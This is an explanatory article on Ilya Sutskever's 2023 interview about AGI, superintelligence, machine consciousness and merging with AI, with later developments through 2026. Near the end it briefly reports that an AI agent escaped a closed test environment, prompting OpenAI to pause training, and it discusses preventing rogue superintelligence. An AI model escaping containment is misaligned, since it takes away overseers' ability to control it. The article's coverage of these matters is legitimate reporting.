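# Ilya Sutskever's 2023 MIT Technology Review interview on superintelligence and merging with AI

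## What was the interview, and what did Sutskever say in it?

On 26 October 2023, MIT Technology Review published a profile of Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, wrote it after a conversation at the company's offices. Sutskever talked about machines that would match and then surpass people, and about his new work on keeping such machines under control. On his way out of the room, he also talked about people who might choose to become "part AI". Three weeks later he helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and journalists went back to the profile for clues to his thinking.

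AIPressRoom, the Lifeboat Foundation and the Michael Dukakis Institute soon reposted parts of the article under its original headline, which mentioned Sutskever's "hopes and fears" about AI. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2023) published a full translation on 31 October.

The conversation centred on a few terms. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, whose connections grow stronger or weaker during training. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text piece by piece. Sutskever used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do any task a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Alignment is the work of making an AI system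 pursue what its makers or users intend.

### From AlexNet to OpenAI

Sutskever had already made important contributions to AI before OpenAI existed. He moved from the Soviet Union to Jerusalem at the age of five and later studied under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, when most AI researchers considered neural networks a dead end. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than any other software of the day. They trained it on a million images using graphics chips designed for video games. Google then bought Hinton's small company, DNNresearch, and hired Sutskever, who showed that the same methods work on sequences such as sentences. The Royal Society, in *Dr Ilya Sutskever FRS*, credits him as co-inventor of both AlexNet and this "sequence to sequence learning".

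Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, called hiring Sutskever "one of the toughest recruiting battles I've ever had", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Who is Ilya Sutskever* for Fortune magazine.

Heaven gets two dates wrong. In the passage that AIPressRoom reposted, he writes that OpenAI recruited Sutskever in 2014, before the company existed. TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* gives 2015 as the year he joined as a founding member, Mollman gives the same year for his departure from Google, and Heaven himself dates the company's founding to 2015 in a later essay. Heaven also writes that the first of the GPT language models behind ChatGPT appeared in 2016. OpenAI published it in June 2018, and it could not have appeared in 2016 because the T stands for "transformer", a network design that Google researchers introduced only in 2017. This second error makes OpenAI's progress look slower than it was, since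 the company went from the first GPT to ChatGPT in under four and a half years, not six.

Altman spent much of the summer of 2023 touring the world to meet politicians. Sutskever, by contrast, "doesn't give a lot of interviews", Heaven writes in the part of the article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Sutskever said little about himself except that he goes to work and then goes home. Earlier that year, however, he had given a long interview on AGI and the difficulty of aligning it, published as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*. In April he had also answered questions before an audience at Stanford University, in a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023).

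### A new priority, a surprise success and AGI

Heaven had come to ask what Sutskever would do next. Sutskever now wanted to work out how to stop a superintelligence from going rogue, rather than build the next GPT or image generator. In the opening summary, which the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted, Heaven calls superintelligence hypothetical and says that Sutskever sees it coming "with the foresight of a true believer". Heaven also writes, "A lot of what Sutskever says is wild", but adds that it would have sounded far wilder a year or two before.

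The article then reviews Sutskever's career. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told Heaven that Sutskever had driven from Toronto to New York and somehow filled the boot of his car with graphics cards that the shop was rationing to one per customer. Sutskever says he bought them online. He did claim credit for a conviction he held in OpenAI's uncertain first years, that "one doesn't bet against deep learning" because researchers get round every obstacle within six months or a year.

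Sutskever had been less confident about ChatGPT. He admitted, with some embarrassment, that before its release in November 2022 he had not known whether it was any good. It gave wrong answers to factual questions, and he expected people to find it dull. The underlying technology had been around for months, but OpenAI added a simple interface and made it free to anyone, and the product drew 100 million users in under two months. In Wallstreetcn's full text, Sutskever explains that the first encounter felt close to a spiritual experience because the computer seemed to understand, and that this impression outlasted the disappointment when the chatbot then produced nonsense. He also credited ChatGPT with making AGI a respectable subject among machine-learning researchers. His admission is relevant to how much weight to give his forecasts, since he was OpenAI's chief scientist and still underestimated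 how well people would receive a product the company was about to release.

Sutskever told Heaven that with AGI, health care could become a thousand times cheaper and a thousand times better, many diseases would be curable, and people could solve global warming. He didn't explain how, and Heaven tells the reader that when nobody has yet built a technology, "you can say whatever you want about it". When pressed on what he meant by AGI, Sutskever said that it "is not meant to be a scientific term", only a useful threshold, and that "if a person can do some task, then AI can do it too". Adgully's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever unlocks AI's future* reproduces this wording. The definition includes no list of tasks and no way of measuring them, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether AI had already reached the threshold. Sutskever was certain that someone would reach it, mainly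 because he thinks a large enough artificial network should be able to do what a brain does. Heaven adds that few experts regard AGI as inevitable and that many think it needs a conceptual breakthrough first.

### "Slightly conscious"

The discussion of brains led Heaven to a tweet Sutskever had posted on 9 February 2022, more than nine months before ChatGPT came out: "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". The tweet caused a small uproar. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also works at Google DeepMind, joked in reply that this was true in the same sense that "a large field of wheat is slightly pasta". Pasta is made from wheat, but a field of wheat is not a small amount of pasta, and adding more wheat does not bring it any closer. Similarly, a network might have some ingredients of a mind without being conscious at all.

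The Independent's *Artificial intelligence may already be 'slightly conscious', AI scientists warn* reported the exchange and included a defence by the MIT researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who was disappointed that so many prominent colleagues ridiculed the idea. Besiroglu was unsure that any existing model was conscious, and Altman thought it very unlikely that GPT-3 or GPT-4 would be. Al-Sibai's *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious* reported that other researchers were angry. Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Be "Slightly Conscious"?* (2022) focused on the word "slightly" and asked whether anyone can be slightly conscious.

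Sutskever addressed that last point at Stanford, not in his interview with Heaven. In Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023), he calls consciousness a matter of degree. A person who is exhausted and drunk has less of it than usual, and he imagines a fairly continuous decline from large primates through dogs and cats to mice and perhaps insects. "Slightly" conscious then means somewhere low on that scale. He also proposed an experiment in which researchers would train an AI for the equivalent of some years on mundane material about balls, castles and toys, leaving out every mention of consciousness, and then describe consciousness to it. If the AI replied that it had been feeling this all along but had lacked the words, and went on to talk about it correctly, Sutskever would find that convincing.

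He said that nobody could run this test yet, because AI systems need far too much data to learn from such a narrow dataset. Although he did not draw this conclusion, nothing ChatGPT says about its own feelings could count as evidence under his test, because language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, much of which describes inner experience.

When Heaven raised the post, Sutskever laughed, but he was not joking. He asked whether Heaven knew about Boltzmann brains. The idea is named after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann and belongs more to thermodynamics than to quantum mechanics, where Heaven puts it. Particles in a disordered gas keep moving at random and occasionally fall into an orderly arrangement by chance. The probability of such a fluctuation is proportional to e^(−ΔS/k), where ΔS is the drop in entropy (a measure of disorder) and k is Boltzmann's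 constant, so it shrinks exponentially as the drop grows. A single brain, complete with false memories of a life, requires a vastly smaller drop than a whole universe. Given unlimited time, chance should therefore produce many more lone brains, each lasting a moment, than worlds in which brains evolve. Cosmologists mostly treat this as a sign that something is wrong with any theory that implies it, because a physicist who accepted the theory would have to conclude that her own memories of the evidence were probably false.

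Sutskever used the Boltzmann brain as a simple comparison for a language model. You talk to the model for a while, and when you finish, the brain is gone, which he showed with a vanishing gesture of his hand. Heaven asked whether he meant that something is there while the network is active. Sutskever said there might be, and that he was not sure but found the possibility very hard to argue against.

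The comparison does capture something about how a chatbot works. The network starts a conversation with its knowledge already in place, as a Boltzmann brain starts with its memories, and it normally keeps nothing afterward. Any experience it has would be brief and have no past, but the analogy doesn't help settle whether it has any. A Boltzmann brain is defined as a physical duplicate of a human brain, so anyone who believes that brains produce experience has a reason to think it has some. That reason doesn't extend to a language model, which is not such a duplicate. It is also unclear what would be popping in and out of existence. The network computes one fragment of text at a time, sits idle between a user's messages, and rereads the transcript to continue, while copies of it serve other people. The short-lived brain might be the session, the single reply, or each step of the computation,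 and Sutskever did not say which. The possibility is hard to argue against, but so are many others about other minds, and that difficulty is not evidence for this one.

The philosopher David Chalmers had already treated the question of machine consciousness more carefully. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) goes through features that leading theories connect with consciousness and that such models seem to lack, among them senses and a body, feedback loops within the network, and unified agency. It concludes that the models of the day were probably not conscious and that their successors might be. Sutskever also leaves that possibility open, but he doesn't give reasons that a reader can check. Ten days before Heaven's profile, MIT Technology Review described Chalmers's assessment in *Minds of machines* (2023), along with his remark that in the 1990s, not knowing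 how ChatGPT worked, he would have given it a good chance of being conscious.

### Superintelligence and the parting remark

Heaven next asked what it could mean for a machine to be smarter than people. Sutskever said that such machines would "see things that we don't see" and pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to the commentators but turned out to be a winning idea that no one had played before. Sutskever asked Heaven to imagine that kind of insight across everything. Heaven writes that he still struggled to picture it.

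This line of thought had led Sutskever to set up the Superalignment team with his colleague Jan Leike in July 2023, to work on aligning superintelligence using a fifth of OpenAI's computing resources. He told Heaven that he was doing it out of self-interest, since it is obviously important that "any superintelligence anyone builds does not go rogue". As a safeguard, he wanted a superintelligence to regard people as parents regard their children. "In my opinion, this is the gold standard," he said, in a passage quoted by the forum user kromem (2023). TIME also quotes him using the human baby as proof that a weaker being can have stronger ones act in its interest.

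When Heaven thought they were done, Sutskever asked whether there would still be room for people in a world with smarter machines, even if they solved the problem of rogue AI. "One possibility", he said, crazy by today's standards but not by those of the future, is that "many people will choose to become part AI", perhaps to keep up. He said only the most daring would try it at first. "Maybe others will follow. Or not." Heaven asked whether he would do it himself, and whether he would be first. Sutskever said he didn't know about being first, but he had thought about doing it and the true answer was maybe.

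### How the press retold it

Heaven's opening summary in the profile says Sutskever believes that people will one day choose to merge with machines, but in the quotation at the end he only raises this as a possibility. Business Today's *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023), published on 31 October, starts the quotation after "One possibility", which turns it into a flat prediction: "Many people will choose to become part AI." The Indian magazine kept a "might" in its headline and its paraphrase. It was less careful with the last exchange, reporting that Sutskever might be among the first, when he had said "maybe" about joining at all and that he did not know about being first.

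Adgully, an Indian marketing site, printed Sutskever's whole statement about merging with AI, but its opening said that he "envisions" the merger. The headline of CoinMarketCap's *Blurring the Lines to OpenAI's Vision of a Future* distorted the statement most, presenting Sutskever's afterthought as the company's vision. His old post about consciousness was also misreported. Mind Matters' *So AI is "Slightly Conscious" Now?* (2023) dated the post to "this week", though it was twenty months old, and omitted "it may be that" from the quotation.

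Coverage of the interview changed emphasis after Altman's removal on 17 November. Mollman's article in Fortune the next day left out merging and consciousness and focused on the fear of a rogue superintelligence, which fitted reports that safety was central to the dispute. He carefully distinguished AGI from superintelligence but misdated AlexNet to 2021.

### Heaven's later view

Heaven returned to the interview two years later in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), published on 30 October 2025 and also circulated as MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*. The essay opens with Sutskever as the model of a believer, a man who has spent his career laying the foundations for a technology that he now finds terrifying. Heaven argues that a machine smarter than people at everything is "a dream, unmoored from reality". He sees several marks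 of conspiracy thinking in the talk of AGI: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, the promise of a better future to those who grasp a hidden truth, and a hope of salvation. He grants that the parallel is inexact and that AI's results are often "jaw-dropping".

This expands on his 2023 warning, and Sutskever's remark that AGI was never meant as a scientific term tends to support it. But to present Sutskever as a believer, Heaven reuses only his confident lines, about a "before and an after" and about superintelligence going rogue, and drops every "maybe". David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made the opposite charge, telling Heaven that the real article of faith was the belief that AGI will not come.

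By September 2026, Heaven found an attack on vital infrastructure by a swarm of AI agents less far-fetched than he once had. He wrote this in MIT Technology Review's *Could AI really kill us all?* (2026), in which he and his colleague Grace Huckins answered subscribers' questions. He still ruled out AI killing everyone. Huckins thought it unlikely, but noted that the pessimists' forecasts about AI's abilities and alignment had lately proved uncomfortably accurate.

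## What did he expect of AGI and superintelligence, and what has happened since?

Sutskever defined AGI as an AI that can do any task a person can. This is a high standard that no single human meets, because nobody can do everything that other people can do. A heart surgeon, for example, usually can't also translate Finnish contracts or rewire a house. The definition also makes no exception for physical work. He has since repeated the idea in plainer words, "AI will do all the things that we can do", which TechRadar featured in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

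At other times he set a lower bar for AGI. A forum post, *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, transcribes part of a conversation with Sven Strohband in which Sutskever described AGI as "kind of like a co-worker". This bar is lower because a good co-worker only needs to do one job well. He described superintelligence as "something far more capable than that".

### The argument from the brain

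Sutskever told Heaven that he hadn't always believed a neural network could do everything. "But it was the mountain to climb", he said, in a passage quoted on Wikiquote. His main reason for thinking a network could do everything was a comparison with the brain, which he had used for years to make a narrower point.

In 2015 an interviewer asked Sutskever why deep learning could mimic human vision. He replied, in MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, that people recognise an object in a fraction of a second although their neurons are very slow. In that time the brain can take only a few steps in sequence, even if a vast number of neurons work in parallel at each step. Each layer of a deep network is likewise one step in which many simple units work in parallel, so a network with a modest number of layers should be able to do what the brain does in that fraction of a second.

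In O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he put the number at 10 or 15 layers and said he had seen the argument in a paper from the early 1980s. He may have meant one that Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard published in 1982. They reasoned that a neuron needs a few milliseconds to act and a person can complete many complex tasks in a few hundred milliseconds, so those tasks must take fewer than about a hundred steps. AlexNet recognised objects with eight layers, which supported the argument for that task.

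By March 2023 Sutskever had widened the claim, saying in an interview excerpted on Wikiquote that if you train a large, deep network on a big enough dataset that "specifies some complicated task that people do", you "will succeed necessarily". In his interview with Heaven, he extended the claim to anything a brain can do.

This is a good argument that AGI is possible. The brain is a physical object that performs these tasks, so some physical device can perform them. But the argument doesn't show when or how AGI could be built, and it weakens as the tasks get longer. Counting steps works for a glance at a photograph, but a mathematician can spend years proving a theorem, making notes, abandoning ideas and learning new techniques along the way. We can infer little about that from a limit on what the brain can do in half a second. Even if some network could do a job, known training methods might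 not find it. The 2023 version also needs a dataset that specifies the task, and for much human work nobody has one.

Another assumption is that an artificial unit does roughly as much as a brain cell. Sutskever later conceded that human neurons might do more computing than people think, which would make the job harder. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, he predicted that AI would overcome its main limitations, but added, "I'm not saying how by the way, and I'm not saying when", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence*.

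In the passage that AIPressRoom reposted, Sutskever's rule about never betting against deep learning suggests that each obstacle takes six months or a year to overcome. He is extrapolating from a run of successes, which is sensible while new obstacles resemble the old ones but much less so if they don't.

Sutskever's only example of superintelligence was AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. In the full text from Wallstreetcn, he presents the program as a limited superintelligence that already exists. The move shows that a machine can exceed human expertise in a game people had studied for thousands of years. But every game of Go has an undisputed winner, and AlphaGo could play against itself millions of times and learn from each result. Most human work has no such clear result, and Sutskever didn't explain how a machine would learn to excel at it.

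### What he dated and what he didn't

The interview gives no year for either AGI or superintelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2023, Dwarkesh Patel had asked Sutskever how long AI would be economically valuable before AGI arrived, and Sutskever said it was hard to be precise.

OpenAI's official posts were bolder. On 22 May 2023, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. On 5 July, Sutskever and Leike went further in *Introducing Superalignment*, writing that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". They said in a footnote that they were very uncertain about the speed of progress and had chosen superintelligence over AGI because it was the harder target.

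The conversation with Strohband came out on 17 July. In it Sutskever asks the listener to fast-forward "some number of years, a decade let's say", which sounds more like a way to picture the future than a forecast. He also mentions a post OpenAI had published "yesterday" that proposed an international organisation to set standards. That fits the May post much better than the July one, so he was probably speaking on 23 May. If so, the "ten years" and the "decade" are one estimate, given on two successive days. That November, Mollman wrote that Sutskever believed superintelligence could come within ten years. None of these statements includes a probability.

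In private he seems to have thought AGI was close. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reprints long passages from the extract in The Atlantic. A researcher told Hao that in the summer of 2023, Sutskever mentioned a bunker while explaining a plan to new colleagues. When the researcher asked what bunker he meant, Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He said the scientists behind AGI would need protection because governments would badly want the technology, though going inside would be optional. Two more people told Hao that he often talked about the bunker. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, asked Sutskever and OpenAI for comment but received none before publication.

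Sutskever said the bunker would come before AGI, but he didn't say when AGI would arrive. The remark suggests he expected the people in the room to need the shelter themselves, and so was thinking in years rather than generations. More directly, Hinton told Hao that Sutskever by then believed AGI was imminent. Hao's sources say he was also losing faith that OpenAI could keep up the technical progress needed to reach it. The two beliefs are compatible, since he told Heaven that AGI might come from OpenAI or from some other company.

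### The revision of November 2025

Two years later Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and talked to Patel again for Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). This time he criticised the term AGI itself, which he said people had coined in reaction to narrow programs that could beat a chess champion and do nothing else. Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text, then reinforced the idea because it improves a model at almost everything at once. In his view AGI and pre-training both "overshot the target". In that sense of the term, "a human being is not an AGI", since people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and instead learn as they go.

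He therefore described a different goal, a system capable of continual learning, meaning that it keeps learning after people start using it. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel summed this up as a mind that can learn to do every job, as opposed to one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. By 2025 he cared more about how a system learns than about what it can do, which had been the basis of his 2023 threshold.

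Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, it brings back the first. He also compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that today's models resemble the first. He suspected that companies made the problem worse by choosing training exercises that resemble the published tests, so that scores rise faster than usefulness.

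He attributed part of the trouble to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and receives a score. In the simplest form, the model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and the training then applies that one score to every step. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Researchers call this kind of running estimate of how well things are going a value function. Sutskever thinks people have a very robust one, which is how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher grading every move. He said value functions would make training more efficient, but he considered weak generalization the deeper problem.

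Sutskever accepted that evolution has prepared people to learn sight and movement quickly, because our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, so he concluded that humans have a better general method of learning. He called the human example "a proof that it can be done". This repeats the earlier argument from the brain and has the same gap, because he said that he had opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances prevented him from discussing them.

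He also said that researchers looked for new ideas from 2012 to 2020, then mostly scaled up the same recipe from 2020 to 2025. He now expected a return to looking for new ideas, because he doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Current methods, he said, "will go some distance and then peter out". He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045.

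His dates changed less than his view of the method. His 2023 estimate of ten years points to 2033, well within the new range, although "this decade" now looks like the most optimistic end of it. He still believed in neural networks, telling Patel that there was "nothing deep learning can't do", but he no longer emphasized size. He also no longer seemed to trust his rule of thumb about obstacles, since he now allowed 5 to 20 years for one that, by that rule, would have been overcome by the end of 2026.

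Sutskever had a commercial reason to prefer ideas to scale, because SSI had raised $3 billion and its rivals had raised far more. But he accepted that more computing power helps once an idea has been shown to work. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that when Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026 and promised it about ten times as much computing power, he said publicly that SSI had research worth scaling.

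### How both positions look in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

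Four days later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

These results are what Sutskever had in mind when he talked about move 37. They are original and go beyond anything the experts had managed. They also come from the kind of intellectual work most like Go, because a proof checker can determine whether an argument works, much as the rules of Go determine who has won.

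The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on messier work, using freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often judges consider an agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while two other recent models scored about 21%.

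Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met its standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

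By Sutskever's 2023 definition, nobody has built AGI. People have already completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, but the best agent still falls short on nearly 59% of them. His definition covers every task, so one failure is enough to rule a system out, and success on the Riemann hypothesis can't make up for a badly chosen finding in a research report. AI is much closer to meeting the co-worker standard. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully (Fortune, 2026), but many human colleagues also need help during a day's work.

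Progress has not petered out since November 2025 in any ordinary sense. That month, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast that AI might make small discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, as summarised by Rediff (2025). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is not a small discovery, came more than a year before 2028. Jakub Pachocki, who followed Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling. So far, events have favoured his view of scaling over Sutskever's.

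Sutskever told Patel that the models would keep improving without becoming what he was after, and that companies might earn "stupendous revenue" even if their methods stalled. These qualifications make it hard to say what would count against his prediction before 2030.

His diagnosis has held up better. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but are 17 points apart on its measure of real work, which is the kind of gap between tests and usefulness that he described. Pachocki concedes that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure, and that OpenAI lacks a "satisfactory theory of generalization". The labs may have worked around poor generalization, without fixing it, by training on ever more kinds of task. That would vindicate Sutskever's 2023 view over his 2025 one.

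The sceptics deserve some credit. Heaven wrote in 2023 that many researchers thought AGI would need a conceptual breakthrough, and he contrasted them with Sutskever, who said much the same himself two years later. They can also fairly complain that outsiders can't check a forecast that depends on a principle Sutskever won't disclose. Heaven's later judgement, that a machine smarter than people at everything is a dream "unmoored from reality", deserves less credit. No such machine exists, but when Heaven published that line in October 2025, the best agent could do one freelance project in forty to a professional standard, and the figure is now two in five.

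### Would rivals cooperate and grow more cautious?

Sutskever also told Patel that fierce competitors would begin to collaborate on AI safety, and pointed to a first small step by OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he had predicted this in a talk about three years earlier. The nearest match is a TED talk recorded on 17 October 2023, only two years earlier. Its description in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI* mentions his hopes for "unprecedented collaboration". He also expected all the companies to become "much more paranoid" once AI started to feel powerful, which it did not yet do because of its mistakes.

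OpenAI's public statements have become more cautious. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They also disclosed that in September OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. This fits Sutskever's prediction well, since the caution followed a display of AI's power. Yet Pachocki also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

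Cooperation has progressed less. Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. A model that typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better prediction. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. 余 noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join the alliance that Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others formed in July to share open-source safety tools.

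The proposal also goes back to at least May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in their post that the labs agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year, and that an international agency inspect the most powerful systems. Three and a half years later, two of the three were still asking their rivals for an agreement.

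## Why did he think people would merge with AI, and does he still?

In his parting remark to Heaven, Sutskever said that many people might choose to become "part AI", but he was describing a world in which researchers had already solved the problem of rogue AI. He did not give a date or name a device.

He gave Heaven almost no reason for the idea beyond a wish to keep up with AI. He explained his reasons in two other interviews that year.

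In a March 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether he would be satisfied in "an AI retirement home". Sutskever expected the world to change so much after AGI that people would struggle to understand or contribute to it. He thought some would therefore become part AI, to expand their minds and help solve the hardest problems. When Patel asked whether he would do so himself, Sutskever replied, "It is very tempting." He also said he would find it "very unexciting" if governments ran society as an AGI told them to, because he wanted people to be free to make their own mistakes.

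Sutskever makes the fuller argument in his conversation with Sven Strohband, released that July. In the transcript in *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he lists three challenges. The first is alignment, which he compares to nuclear safety, where a reactor must not melt down even if an earthquake strikes or someone drives a truck into it. The second is that people with their own interests would control these systems. He hoped that superintelligence itself would help with that.

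The third challenge is natural selection. Sutskever says that even a world that had dealt with the other two and enjoyed abundance, health and long life would change, because selection also works on ideas and organisations. He offers one possible response, "Maybe the Neuralink solution of people becoming part AI", then adds, "I don't know." Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, makes a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading the brain's signals or sending signals to it.

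He didn't explain how selection could harm people whose AI is friendly, but competition between companies is one way it could happen. Some companies might wait for a human manager to approve each decision while others leave everything to AI. If the second kind decides faster and makes no more mistakes, it will grow at the expense of the first. Eventually most of the economy could run without people, even though nobody intended to exclude them. People who were part AI might be able to keep pace.

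### The "Neuralink++" argument

Sutskever returned to the problem in his November 2025 interview with Patel, who asked how a world full of powerful AIs could stay stable. Sutskever thought things could go well for quite some time if the first such systems cared about people and other sentient beings. In the short term, everyone might have a "universal high income". But governments and political arrangements don't last forever, so he also wanted an answer for the long run.

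One approach is to give every person an AI that does their bidding. The AI earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's interests in politics and writes a short report on what it has done. The owner reads it and replies, "Great, keep it up." Even though the AI is loyal and the person is well off, the person is "no longer a participant", which Sutskever called a precarious place to be.

His solution was for people to become part AI "with some kind of Neuralink++". The device would transmit the AI's understanding to the person "wholesale", so the person would be fully involved in whatever situation the AI was in. "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution," he said, and then called it "the answer to the equilibrium".

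| Interview | Problem | Mechanism | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2023 | People can't understand or contribute to a fast-changing world | None given | "Very tempting" for himself |
| Strohband, released July 2023 | Natural selection upsets any settlement | "The Neuralink solution" | "I don't know" |
| Heaven, October 2023 | Room for people beside smarter AI | None given | "Maybe" for himself |
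| Patel, November 2025 | People stop taking part in their own affairs | "Neuralink++", which passes on the AI's understanding whole | Dislikes it but calls it "the answer" |

Two years after the profile, he still believed in merging, and more firmly than when he spoke to Heaven. He no longer sounded attracted to it, though the comparison is imperfect because Patel didn't ask him again whether he would do it himself.

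### Altman's and Musk's versions

Sutskever's colleagues had been discussing the idea for years. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because he thought two species that both want to dominate the planet would come into conflict. Otherwise, people might serve only as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

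Altman fears a fight between people and machines, and merging is his way to prevent it. Sutskever assumes that alignment has already prevented that fight and worries about what happens to people afterwards. Altman also defines merging much more broadly, writing that we could plug electrodes into our brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". A chatbot friend would not help the person in Sutskever's example, who already has a devoted AI and reads its reports.

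Altman expected the merge sooner than most people did because computing hardware and the number of AI researchers were both growing exponentially, which he called a "double exponential". But multiplying two exponentials only gives a faster exponential, so this reasoning overstates how quickly progress would accelerate. His forecast may still be right.

Musk's case for merging with AI is about speed of communication. At a conference in Dubai in February 2017, he said that a person typing on a phone produces about 10 bits a second, while computers communicate at about a trillion. He argued that a faster link to the brain could help people stay useful and perhaps help them control AI. Neuralink's stated aim, as CoinMarketCap quotes it, is to "achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence".

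### What the implants do now

Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic from Arizona, received Neuralink's first implant on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about where he wants a cursor to go, software moves it there, so he can browse the web and play chess and video games without using his hands. The implant doesn't give him a language model's knowledge or reasoning. In *The Merge*, a November 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine, Vance calls Arbaugh the closest thing we have to a cyborg, but he overstates what the implant does when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

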